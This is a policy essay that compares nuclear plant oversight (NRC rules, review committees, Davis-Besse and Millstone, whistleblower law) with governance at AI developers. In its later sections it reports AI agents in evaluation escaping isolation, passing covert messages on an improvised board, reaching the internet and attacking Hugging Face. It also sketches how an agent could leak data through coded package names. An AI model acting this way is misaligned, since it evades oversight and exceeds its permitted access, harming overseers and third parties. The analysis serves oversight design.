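A committee that meets twice a year depends on people who are at the plant every day. The largest such group is the nuclear oversight department. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations protects it from cost and schedule pressure. Its staff must have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that the plant has carried them out. They must report to a level of management high enough to ensure they have both. Auditors may not audit areas for which they are directly responsible.

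Under the NRC's *Content of Standard Technical Specifications, Section 5.0, Administrative Controls* (1993), quality assurance staff may report to an onsite manager as long as they are independent of operating pressures. The NRC kept this wording when it revised its template. Many utilities have these staff report to a corporate executive instead, which is safer because an auditor whose pay depends on the site's managers will feel operating pressure even if the organisation chart shows the auditor as independent.

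After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required companies applying for new operating licences to set up an independent safety engineering group (NUREG-0737, item I.B.1.2). Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1981), the manual its staff used to judge applications, the group needed at least five full-time engineers with no other duties. They had to work at the plant but report to a senior technical executive offsite, outside the management chain for power production. They also had to give management a summary of their work at least once a month.

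These engineers looked for dangers that the rules had missed, whereas auditors mostly check whether people follow the rules. They studied how the plant behaved, read the NRC's notices and reports from other plants, and watched operations and maintenance to confirm that workers did the job correctly. Someone with this duty at Three Mile Island would have had a reason to read about the stuck valve in Ohio. The engineers needed only a degree in engineering and two to four years' experience in the field, including at least one in nuclear. A young engineer could easily lose an argument with a plant manager, so reporting to an offsite executive probably mattered more than the group's size.

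### Changes without the NRC's approval

Staff at a nuclear plant constantly replace pumps, rewrite procedures and install new instruments, and the NRC could not approve every change in advance. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes a utility may make without that approval.

The rule compares each change with the final safety analysis report, a multi-volume document that describes the plant and shows how it would survive a set of accidents. Suppose a utility wants to install a new model of cooling pump that takes longer to start. Engineers first do a quick screening to see whether the change could adversely affect anything the report relies on. Repainting the pump usually would not, so that work can go ahead with a short record. A slower start might, so the engineers must do a full evaluation against eight criteria.

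Four of the criteria cover changes that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident the report already covers, the likelihood of a malfunction of important equipment, or the consequences of either. Two cover changes that could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result the report did not consider. The last two cover changes that would exceed or alter a design limit on the barriers that hold in radioactive material, or depart from the calculation methods described in the report. If a change meets any of the eight criteria, the utility must apply for a licence amendment. If it meets none, the utility may proceed without NRC approval, but it must keep a written justification and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years. A change to the technical specifications always needs approval.

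Before the NRC revised the rule in 1999, the test was stricter and vaguer. A change raised an "unreviewed safety question" if it might increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all, create a new kind of accident, or reduce a margin of safety. Almost any change might increase a probability slightly, so engineers argued a lot about the word "may" in the rule.

The offsite committee checked the utility's use of this freedom. At Millstone it reviewed proposals that raised an unreviewed safety question, which also had to go to the NRC. It also reviewed the evaluations of changes the plant had already made on its own authority, to verify that none should have gone to the NRC. The plant did not have to wait for the committee before making these changes, but its engineers knew that experts from outside the plant would read their reasoning.

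Self-screening can go badly wrong. When Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant, it concluded under 50.59 that it did not need a licence amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year of use, and inspections found early wear in thousands of tubes. The company permanently closed both reactors in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency's own inspectors for missing weaknesses in the utility's evaluation. The main fault lay in the manufacturer's computer model of steam flow, so the NRC might have approved the design anyway, but a licence amendment would have brought in another set of engineers to examine that model before installation.

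### How the requirements loosened

In October 1993 the NRC removed the section on reviews and audits from its template. By then the section already let a utility use a standing committee, a temporary one, or individual reviewers, provided that nobody reviewed their own work. The agency reasoned that a licence should not repeat what other rules already controlled, and it found grounds for keeping only about half of the administrative provisions. It stated elsewhere that the review and audit functions, including how often they took place, should move to a document under the utility's control.

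Two years later, the NRC's *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* (1995) explained to utilities how to make the move. The rules for review committees, audits and the safety engineering group could go into the quality assurance plan. Utilities had been asking for this because the detailed rules forced them to seek a licence amendment whenever they reorganised a department, which also took up the NRC's time. They still needed approval before reducing a commitment in the plan. Some requirements became looser immediately. Utilities could set most audit intervals according to performance, up to a maximum of two years, so a six-monthly check on known deficiencies could become much less frequent at a plant that was doing well.

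Some companies kept the old duties largely unchanged when they moved them. The quality assurance report that Constellation Energy Nuclear Group filed with the NRC has an appendix on the onsite committee, the offsite board and the safety engineering group. But in 1999 the NRC relaxed the rule for changing quality assurance plans. A utility could now adopt an alternative without asking the NRC first, if the agency had approved it for another plant and the same grounds applied. Once one utility persuades the NRC to let it drop a committee, others can do the same much more easily.

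The industry went further in 2016. Cheap natural gas was pushing down electricity prices, some reactors were closing early, and the utilities had begun a joint campaign to cut their costs by nearly a third. As part of that campaign, their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, issued a series of efficiency bulletins. The Institute's *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee* summarises one of them, EB 16-23, which proposed that utilities scale back the offsite committee in three phases. They would first remove the formal licensing requirement for the committee, then use the two later phases to reduce it to what INPO's objective on independent corporate oversight required.

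The industry's reason was that the committees took too much of senior people's time for the benefit they brought. EB 16-23 promised a process that companies could plan and target better and that would give an accurate picture of the plant's performance. A companion bulletin, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Consolidation of Oversight Meetings*, proposed eliminating many meetings that took up leaders' time "without adequate return on investment". The institute's *Optimized Corporate Oversight and Assessment* aimed to remove redundancy while keeping the right amount of outside perspective.

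This argument has some merit. A rule that makes distinguished engineers read every evaluation and every set of minutes will fill their visits with routine paperwork, all of which staff must prepare. By 2016 each plant also had resident NRC inspectors, regular INPO evaluations and its own auditors. A committee that spends two days on the three systems that worry it most could easily do more good than one that works through a statutory list.

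But that is a case for shortening the agenda, which a utility can do while the legal requirement stays in place. Some redundancy is intentional, since the second group is there to catch what the first missed. The requirement is most useful when money is short, because that is when a company most wants to save on outside experts and is most likely to postpone maintenance. Tying the committee to INPO's objective makes this worse, because the NRC does not enforce INPO's standards and INPO does not publish its plant evaluations. If a utility cuts the committee to a minimum, its directors lose a source of information, and the public may never find out.

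When a rule is moved out of a licence, the public loses its chance to contest changes to that rule. The NRC (1994) replied to a complaint about this from Marvin Lewis of Philadelphia, who said that moving operating limits out of the technical specifications would let utilities change them without a licence amendment or a chance for interested people to intervene. Lewis was writing about limits on equipment, but the same is true of rules for review committees. Few members of the public would have gone to a hearing about a committee's quorum, but the possibility of a hearing gave a company a reason to leave the quorum alone.

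British utilities have less freedom to cut these groups. Every nuclear site licence there requires a nuclear safety committee, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation has a *Technical Inspection Guide* for inspectors who check that companies comply. The committee is advisory, but a company that intends to reject its advice must tell the regulator and explain why.

### Review bodies at AI developers

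OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the best-documented counterpart at an AI company. Under the Preparedness Framework published in April 2025, its members are company leaders from different departments. The group reviews reports on what a model can do and on the safeguards around it, judges the remaining risk, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members and makes the decision, which the SSC can review.

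OpenAI's advisory group closely resembles an onsite review committee, since members of both depend for their careers on the person they advise. OpenAI's framework does not limit the share of members responsible for building or selling the models, and it does not require outside members. It also has no equivalent of the 24-hour notice, so a chief executive could reject the group's advice without the SSC automatically receiving a written warning, though the SSC could ask.

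The framework has a rule similar to 50.59. It requires a new review when the conditions of a model's deployment change so much that the existing reports on it no longer reasonably apply. This test is sensible but vaguer than the NRC's eight criteria. It also concerns deployment, so a change to a test environment like the one behind the Hugging Face breach would probably not trigger it.

Anthropic has given much of this work to one person, the responsible scaling officer. Under the versions of its safety framework in force in 2024 and 2025, the officer approved training and deployment decisions together with the chief executive, oversaw how staff applied the policy, and told the board about serious breaches of it. Because he shared in the decisions, the officer had more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group. In 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief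 science officer. Kaplan understands the models very well, but under the NRC's rule, safety engineers could not have reported to him, because he was a leader of the part of the company that makes the product. A single officer also has no colleagues in the role to overrule him or notice what he misses. The policy partly made up for this by requiring advice from experts inside and outside the company.

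Google DeepMind uses councils of executives. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products against the company's principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very capable systems. Under the company's 2025 safety framework, when a model reaches a level that calls for extra protection, a governance body such as one of these councils approves the response plan. Google has published little about who sits on the councils or how they vote, and outsiders cannot tell whether a council has ever rejected a plan.

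These bodies all belong to management. Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, proposed in 2023 that developers should also have an internal audit function, a permanent team that reports to the board and checks whether the company's risk management works. He drew on a model common in banking, in which the people who do the work manage its risks, risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both. Auditors could find weak practices before they cause harm, give directors a more accurate picture than management would, and offer employees somewhere to take concerns.

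Schuett also warned that good auditors who understand frontier models are scarce, that the team would add work for researchers, and that it could give directors false confidence if it tested only whether staff followed procedures. Nuclear plants have had this last problem too, which the safety engineering group was meant to address. The White House Accord does not require that its internal team report outside the research organisation or be protected from pressure to meet launch schedules. A company could quickly add both requirements by copying the relevant paragraph of Appendix B into its own policy.

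### A hypothetical charter for an AI developer

No AI developer has the following charter. It combines the older nuclear rules with the British duty to explain a rejection, and shortens the timetable because a training run can change daily.

1. The board's safety committee appoints seven members: a chair from outside the research organisation; specialists in security, model evaluation, training and infrastructure; and two people from outside the company.
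2. A quorum is the chair and four others, including one outsider. Only a minority of those present may be responsible for building or selling the model under review.
3. The committee meets monthly, and within two working days of an urgent request.
4. An engineer must refer a change before making it if the change would let a model reach a new system or network; give it new passwords or permissions; weaken monitoring; create a danger that the model's written safety assessment does not cover; or apply existing controls to a much more capable model.
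5. If none of these applies, the engineer signs a form explaining why and proceeds. Each month the internal auditors give the committee a random sample of the forms.
6. The committee advises and the head of research decides. If he rejects its advice, he sends his reasons to the board's safety committee and waits 24 hours before acting.
7. The committee may order an audit of any system used to train or test models.
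8. The company keeps the minutes for as long as it keeps the model.

Suppose the company is training a model to write software. The model works as an agent inside a sandbox, a set of computers with no internet access. Many tasks fail because the sandbox lacks software packages the agent needs. On Monday morning an engineer asks to connect the sandbox to the public registry where programmers download these packages.

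The engineer has to refer the change both because the model would reach a new network and because the safety assessment assumed that it had no outside connection. Meanwhile, training continues in the old sandbox, so the delay causes some tasks to fail but does not leave expensive chips idle. On Tuesday afternoon the chair meets with the security, evaluation and training specialists and one outsider. Of the five, only the training specialist is responsible for the model, so the meeting has a quorum.

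The request describes the connection as download-only, but the security specialist explains that an agent can still send information out through the address it requests, for example by asking for a package whose name contains a coded message. The registry also contains malicious packages, and one of those could give an attacker access to the sandbox. The evaluation specialist asks what the model has done when a task was impossible, and learns that it sometimes tried to get around its restrictions. The outsider asks who watches the logs at three in the morning, and is told that nobody does. An automatic alarm pages an engineer, who took forty minutes to respond in the last drill.

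The committee recommends keeping a copy of the registry inside the company. Staff would scan new packages and update the copy every day, and the agent would never connect to anything outside. If that proved inadequate, the committee would consider a direct connection for a few agents, with a person watching and an automatic cut-off. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's quality assurance report set a similar limit when engineers had not finished checking a design. Work could proceed only to a marked hold point, which had to come before the work became irreversible.

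The head of research may still prefer the direct connection, because building the copy will take three days. He can have the direct connection only after writing to the board's safety committee and waiting a day. Most executives would probably accept the copy. If he writes, the directors will have his reasons and a day to object before the connection opens.

The charter would be less effective if the engineer never filled in the form. Someone fixing a fault late at night might add an address to a list of permitted connections without thinking of it as a new kind of network access, and a model that writes the company's configuration files could do the same. The auditors' monthly sample would miss these changes because it includes only completed forms. The company could prevent some of them by making the firewall refuse any new connection without an approval number that only a person can issue.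 Auditors would also need to regularly compare the open connections with the ones the committee has seen.

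## How bad news reaches directors

A committee can only act on problems reported to it. At a nuclear plant, a report usually starts when a worker notices something odd. Several people then handle the report, and any of them can decide that it isn't worth passing on.

### A report's route at a reactor

Suppose a technician sees a white crust under a valve. In most US reactors the cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, and a small leak leaves a crust like this when it dries. The technician writes a condition report, the basic entry in the corrective action program. Anyone on site can write one, and a plant typically collects thousands a year on problems ranging from broken lights to failed pumps.

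A licensed senior operator soon reads the report and decides whether the valve can still do its job. If it can't, the technical specifications may set a deadline for repair. A group of managers then ranks the report, usually the next working day. For the most serious problems, a team must find the root cause, including why the organisation let the problem happen, and prevent it from happening again. For less serious ones, a single engineer works out the likely cause. For the least serious, someone wipes off the crust, tightens the valve and closes the report.

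Ranking a problem's significance matters more than any other step in reporting it. Appendix B, the federal quality assurance rule, requires plants to promptly correct every problem that affects quality, but to determine the cause and tell higher management only when the problem is significant. The managers who rank a problem therefore decide how thoroughly it is investigated and how senior the next person to hear of it will be.

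If a report is ranked too low, others may catch the mistake. Staff code each report by equipment and type of fault, and analysts look for patterns. One crusted seal means little, but fifteen in a year might mean the plant is buying the wrong seals. A corrective action review board of managers checks the quality of the investigations. The nuclear oversight department audits the whole program, and if plant managers ignore its findings, it can take the findings to the chief nuclear officer and then to the chief executive.

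Workers who have given up on their managers, or are afraid of them, can go to the employee concerns program, an office outside the plant's chain of command that takes complaints in confidence and investigates them. The NRC encourages utilities to have one but does not require it. Workers can also go straight to the NRC.

Directors see few individual reports. They see how many are open, how old they are, how they are trending, and whatever the oversight groups choose to raise. The head of nuclear oversight or the chair of the offsite review committee can tell them privately what these summaries leave out, but the industry limits this private channel. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) asks utilities to brief directors periodically on the results of oversight, but it also makes line management "the primary source of information and the only source of direction".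 Plant managers should not have to take orders from auditors, but most of what directors hear still comes from the people they are supposed to oversee.

### The rule that protects staff

Reporting to directors doesn't work if workers are afraid to write the first report. INPO defines a safety-conscious work environment as "freedom to raise concerns without fear of retribution" and treats it as one element of a strong safety culture.

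An NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.7, bars utilities and their contractors from firing or otherwise punishing an employee for telling the company or the NRC about a possible violation of nuclear safety law, refusing to take part in an illegal practice, or testifying to Congress. It also bars them from using an employment contract or legal settlement to keep workers from going to the NRC.

The NRC can fine a company that retaliates against workers for raising concerns, or take action against its licence. Dismissed workers who want their jobs back must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days and show that their report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for a legitimate reason.

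### Millstone, where managers resisted the news

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer there, realised that each time staff refuelled Unit 1, they moved all its fuel into a storage pool soon after shutdown. The plant's licence documents assumed they would normally move about a third of it, after a longer wait. If cooling equipment failed at the wrong moment, the pool could overheat.

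Galatis pressed his managers for many months, then went to the NRC, and in 1995 joined an outside group in a formal petition. By the end of March 1996 all three reactors had shut down, and that June the NRC ruled that none could restart without a vote of its commissioners. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again.

The refuelling practice was no secret. The onsite and offsite committees both had reason to question it, but it went on for years.

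In September 1996 an NRC review group reported that Millstone's work environment had been unhealthy for several years and that managers did not tolerate dissent. Problems went unresolved, managers were reluctant to admit mistakes, and the employee concerns program did not work. In 1993 the NRC had fined the company $100,000 over its treatment of another engineer, Paul Blanch, who had raised a problem with safety instruments. The company had an office that took complaints, but employees who had seen how Blanch was treated had good reason not to use it.

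The company's own review, in the summer of 1996, blamed top management for weak leadership and for failing to set high standards. *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2004), by Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal, went further, arguing that executives had put cutting costs ahead of the condition of the plants. If that is right, a better way of getting bad news to the top would not have been enough, because the people there had already chosen to put savings first. The NRC later required the company to pay for outsiders to monitor how it treated employees who raised concerns.

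### Davis-Besse, where nobody put the reports together

Workers at Davis-Besse wrote many reports. On 5 March 2002, while repairing cracks in the nozzles that pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, they found by chance a hole in the lid, where leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold in the reactor's pressure, was still doing so, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC task force's findings.

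The warnings went back six years, to 1996, when a worker reported mounds of boric acid scattered across the vessel lid. Staff did not clean it off. They downgraded the report and closed it after two years and nine months, according to *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), a presentation to the NRC by the utility, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC). In 1998 an uneven layer with several fist-sized lumps covered most of the lid, and staff cleaned only part of it. In 2000 a report described deposits that had flowed like lava through the openings around the lid's edge.

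Signs also appeared elsewhere in the building. Crews had been changing the filters on a radiation monitor once a month, but by late 2001 they were changing them every day or two. The air coolers had gone more than six years without cleaning, then needed it nine times in 1999, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Engineers attributed rust in the filters to corroding coolers and pipes and to iron powder left over from an inspection, and did not consider the reactor head as a source. In August 1999 staff installed extra filters to catch the rust. That November an independent laboratory concluded that the particles probably came from a steam leak.

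After the discovery, FENOC's investigators interviewed more than 120 people, read about 700 documents and examined 22 condition reports. In these reports, engineers and operators had underestimated how the problems affected the plant, and managers had given the reports low rankings that required no root-cause analysis. Staff then postponed the repairs or treated the symptoms. Nobody considered what the reports meant together, and no senior manager took charge of the problem.

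The groups that should have caught the mistake had several chances to do so. In August 2002, FENOC's executives went through those chances at a public meeting with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which transcribed it (NRC 2002).

- Quality assurance staff had warned in 1999 that root-cause investigations were poor, that problems kept recurring and that nobody was tracking trends. Lew Myers, FENOC's chief operating officer, said the senior team "didn't do much with that".
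- In 2000 quality assurance reported that the cleaning of the head was thorough. Myers said it was obvious that the auditor had never gone down to the head.
- The independent safety engineering group, which no longer existed by 2002, had reviewed a plan to delay a modification to the structure above the head. It was uneasy and asked whether the work could happen sooner, but in the end it agreed to wait.
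- The corrective action review board met about once a month and looked mainly at the most serious reports, so it would rarely have seen the 22. The board at FENOC's Beaver Valley plant met every week and read lower-ranked reports as well.

The company's nuclear review board, its offsite review committee, also got a misleading account. In July 1999 staff told it that the time between cleanings would get longer because less iron powder was left. FENOC's timeline does not record anyone correcting this after the laboratory's finding in November. The board did not usually meet at the plant during refuelling outages, when the head was accessible, because the staff were too busy. Myers thought an outage might be a good time to bring its members in.

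FENOC's account goes no higher than the review board, so it does not cover what FirstEnergy's own directors knew. Even a director who received all the usual reports might have noticed little. The technical specifications allowed one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and in early 1999 the rate was about 0.8. They allowed no leakage through the vessel itself, but staff blamed the leak on fittings. An audit praised the cleaning. According to the investigators, managers had focused on production since the mid-1990s and "relied on subordinates to escalate concerns", while staff assumed that a problem wasn't serious until someone proved it was. Senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety.

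A list of the plant's ten oldest unresolved problems might have helped directors. The 1996 report on the boric acid was among them, according to working notes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002). A director could read the list in five minutes and, without knowing any metallurgy, ask why a report about acid on the reactor was still open. Sorting by age also works when staff have misjudged a problem's importance. Staff can keep a problem off the list by closing its report too early, as they eventually did with this one, so auditors would also need to check some closed reports.

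FENOC promised to treat any repeated problem as significant, appoint a more senior chair to the corrective action review board and change its bonuses. These changes took time. NRC inspectors found much the same weaknesses in the corrective action program as the plant's own quality assurance staff, whose findings management had not resolved promptly or effectively (NRC, 2004). The reactor did not restart until March 2004. In 2006 FENOC agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information. Directors who rely on what their company tells its regulator can therefore be misled too.

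### The Hugging Face breach as a reporting problem

OpenAI employees saw warning signs for two months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's own disclosures, as reported in Not For Private Gain, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The last column gives the channel that would have carried the news at a nuclear plant.

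| Date in 2026 | What happened | Nuclear channel |
|---|---|---|
| May | From 12 May, agents meant to be isolated from one another exchange messages on an improvised board. A team notices but does not understand the significance. In late May a team sees models reaching the open internet. | Condition report, then trend report |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to the agents. They advise that stopping the evaluation "was not required". | Senior operator's decision, then managers' ranking |
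| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. Staff rebuild it, which erases the message board. | Event investigation with a root cause |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations after a patch. | Restart review by the onsite committee |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. | Immediate notice to executives, the board committee and the NRC |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. | Public event report |

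A corrective action program would probably have recorded the messages in May, because reactor workers are supposed to report things they don't understand. But Davis-Besse gives little reason to think the report would have gone further. Someone would have had to rank its seriousness, and a few agents passing notes would have looked harmless to anyone who didn't know that models were also reaching the internet. A rule like the one FENOC later adopted for repeated problems might have helped more, because a second case of agents getting past their limits would have required a root-cause investigation regardless of how the first was judged.

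On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff were in the position of a reactor's shift supervisor, except that no licence condition specified when they had to stop. At a reactor, other managers would have reviewed their decision within a day or so. Even so, staff at the Davis-Besse plant made a similar decision in May 1998, when a valve leaked during start-up and they chose to use it as it was, without a safety evaluation. By September the valve was missing two nuts and was inoperable. Review by other managers might have helped at OpenAI, but only if those managers had been more willing to stop than the ones at Davis-Besse.

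The crash on 4 July was the clearest chance to find out what was going on, since something had visibly broken. Staff at a nuclear plant would normally preserve the evidence before repairing anything. OpenAI's rebuild erased the message board as a side effect, which removed a sign of the underlying problem. The extra filters at Davis-Besse also removed a sign of the problem, by keeping the air clean while the leak continued.

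Before evaluations resumed on 7 July, an onsite review committee would have asked whether anyone had found the cause. The patch evidently hadn't fixed it, because within about three days of losing the board they used to communicate, the agents had found another way to do so. Davis-Besse's restarts are also discouraging. The plant restarted after its 1996 and 1998 outages with acid still on the reactor head, and after its 2000 outage with quality assurance mistakenly saying the head was clean. Restart reviews became much stricter after the hole in the head was found, when the NRC set up its own panel to oversee the plant.

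Davis-Besse suggests that, of these channels, the emergency one would have worked. Within days, workers realised how bad the corrosion was, and an NRC inspection team was on its way by 12 March. But the channel works only if someone recognises the emergency. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI realised that its models were behind the attack only about a week later, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI confirmed this to Hugging Face roughly ten days after the attack began, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

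On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", so the committee was involved by then. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the messages in May, the June alert, the crash or the decision to resume. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed and what the committee did. If nobody told the committee, its power to halt a release was useless for two months. If someone did, the committee let the tests continue, which would be a failure of judgment.

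METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published a 91-page analysis in August, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The first three warnings came before then. FENOC's investigators, a mix of company employees and outside consultants, by contrast went through more than twenty years of data to find out why the organisation had missed the problem. OpenAI's own 37-page report covers the earlier alerts, but no outside body has published a similar study of why they went no further.

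Since ranking is the weakest step, an AI developer could let some reports skip it. Any confirmed case of a model reaching a system outside its test environment could go to the chair of the SSC within a day, however minor it looked. But a chair who got thirty such notes a week would soon stop reading them, and there could be many, since one OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The chair could more easily use a monthly count of all cases, with separate notes only for models that had got past a control on purpose or for the second time.

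### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he was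 told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and denied it. Wang warned that remaining employees would conclude they could be next.

OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, but they would not discuss it publicly because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that safety debates there were often highly critical, and that they had supported the work of all three. The company was also finalising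 contracts with outside assessors and agreed with the researchers that models should be kept monitorable.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence. A company can have good reason to dismiss employees who share confidential material without permission, even with a respected research group. But employees can't easily answer an accusation that the company won't spell out. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up, because they can see that three outspoken researchers lost their jobs but not why.

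The researchers addressed their open letter to OpenAI's board, the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, so the SSC received their warning at the same time as the public. This is a bad way for directors to learn what their safety staff think. Directors would have a better chance of hearing such warnings if the SSC met privately with departing safety researchers, which it could do whether or not the company wanted it to.

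### Two whistleblower laws

10 CFR 50.7, which protects nuclear workers who raise safety concerns, does not apply to AI developers. The closest equivalent is SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. Federal and state employment laws give some further protection, including a general California rule for workers who report illegal conduct.

| | 10 CFR 50.7 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
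| Who has protection | Employees of utilities and their contractors | Employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | Possible violations of nuclear safety law | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's safety requirements |
| Whom they can tell | Their employer, the NRC, Congress or an official proceeding | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their manager or a colleague with power to investigate |
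| Who enforces it | The NRC, through fines and licence action; the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement | The courts, if the employee sues |
| What directors receive | Nothing specified | At large developers, reports from an anonymous channel at least once a quarter |

The nuclear rule protects more people and many more kinds of report than SB 53 does. Federal rules require a plant to fix almost any defect in its safety equipment, so almost any defect is a possible violation, and a worker who reports a crusty valve is protected. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An OpenAI employee who reported the agents' messages in May would have had trouble showing that they posed such a risk.

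Employees could instead report that their company was not following its own published safety framework, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. But developers write these frameworks themselves, and employees can safely report less when the framework is narrow. OpenAI's compliance framework under the law, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, largely covers models deployed outside the company, according to Not For Private Gain. It might therefore not cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which happened in internal testing.

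Neither law lists a private evaluator such as METR among the people an employee can tell. SB 53 might not help Balesni and Korbak if OpenAI dismissed them only for sharing confidential information with METR. They would have a stronger case if it dismissed them for warning their managers and those warnings met the law's threshold. They would have to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The test is essentially the same in nuclear cases, and it would force OpenAI to show a court the evidence it has kept private.

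SB 53 goes further than the nuclear rule in requiring that directors be informed. A large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, give whoever files a report monthly updates, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. Officers and directors accused in a report must not receive it. At OpenAI these reports go to the company's board rather than to the SSC, but the SSC's chair is entitled to whatever the company's directors regularly receive. Quarterly reports may also come too late, since the agents' first messages and the attack on Hugging Face were only sixty days apart.

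## The regulator behind the committee, and what AI companies face instead

A chief nuclear officer can legally ignore directors' advice about a leaking valve, but knows that a federal inspector may be reading a report on the same valve. A utility's advisory committee has influence largely because the NRC can shut the plant.

### Licences and resident inspectors

No company may run a commercial reactor in the United States without an NRC licence. An initial licence lasts up to 40 years, and the agency can renew it for 20 years at a time. It can also amend, suspend or revoke a licence. If needed for safety, an order can take effect at once, with any hearing held afterwards. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators slept on duty in the control room. The reactors stayed shut for about two years, and the head of the utility,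 Philadelphia Electric, retired early.

Most plants have at least two resident inspectors. They have an office on site, can go almost anywhere without an escort, sit in on managers' meetings and read the reports that workers file in the corrective action program. The NRC moves them to another plant after some years so they don't grow too close to the staff. A resident inspector can't order a shutdown alone, but can quickly reach officials who can.

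Inspectors sometimes miss problems, though, and their superiors sometimes delay action. Resident inspectors at Davis-Besse missed the acid corrosion that ate into the reactor head for years. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff worried about cracked nozzles at similar reactors and drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year. FENOC objected, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had influenced the decision.

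### How one finding can lead to a shutdown

Since 2000 the NRC has graded plants through its Reactor Oversight Process. It gives each inspection finding a colour, usually based on how much the problem raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. To estimate that increase, analysts use a computer model of how equipment failures could combine to melt the core. They compare the normal result with one in which the faulty part is out of action, and allow for how long the part was faulty. They grade security and emergency planning findings with decision charts instead.

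The colours then determine the plant's column in a table called the action matrix, which sets the NRC's response.

| Colour | Added risk of core damage per year | Column after one such finding | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | Inspects as usual while the utility fixes the problem |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 2 | Checks the utility's own root-cause investigation |
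| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3 | Sends a team that also looks for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Sends a large team to examine management, the corrective action program and safety culture |

Smaller findings add up, so three white findings in the same area of safety count as much as one yellow. A fifth column, for unacceptable performance, has no colour. The NRC puts a plant there when it no longer trusts the utility to run the plant safely, and is then expected to issue an order changing, suspending or revoking the licence.

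TVA's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama went most of the way along this path. In October 2010 a valve at Unit 1 failed to open. The valve was part of a system that would cool the core in an accident. Its disc had come off the stem, so it had probably been useless for more than a year while the reactor ran. TVA blamed a manufacturing defect, but the NRC held the utility responsible for not finding the fault sooner. The NRC graded the finding red in May 2011, and TVA appealed unsuccessfully.

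The red finding put Unit 1 in the fourth column. Inspectors returned in stages over the next two years, starting with the plant's valves and ending with how TVA managed the whole site. TVA had to draw up an improvement plan and show that it was working. The NRC returned the unit to routine oversight in early 2014. If the inspectors had found that the reforms were failing, only one column would have remained before a shutdown order.

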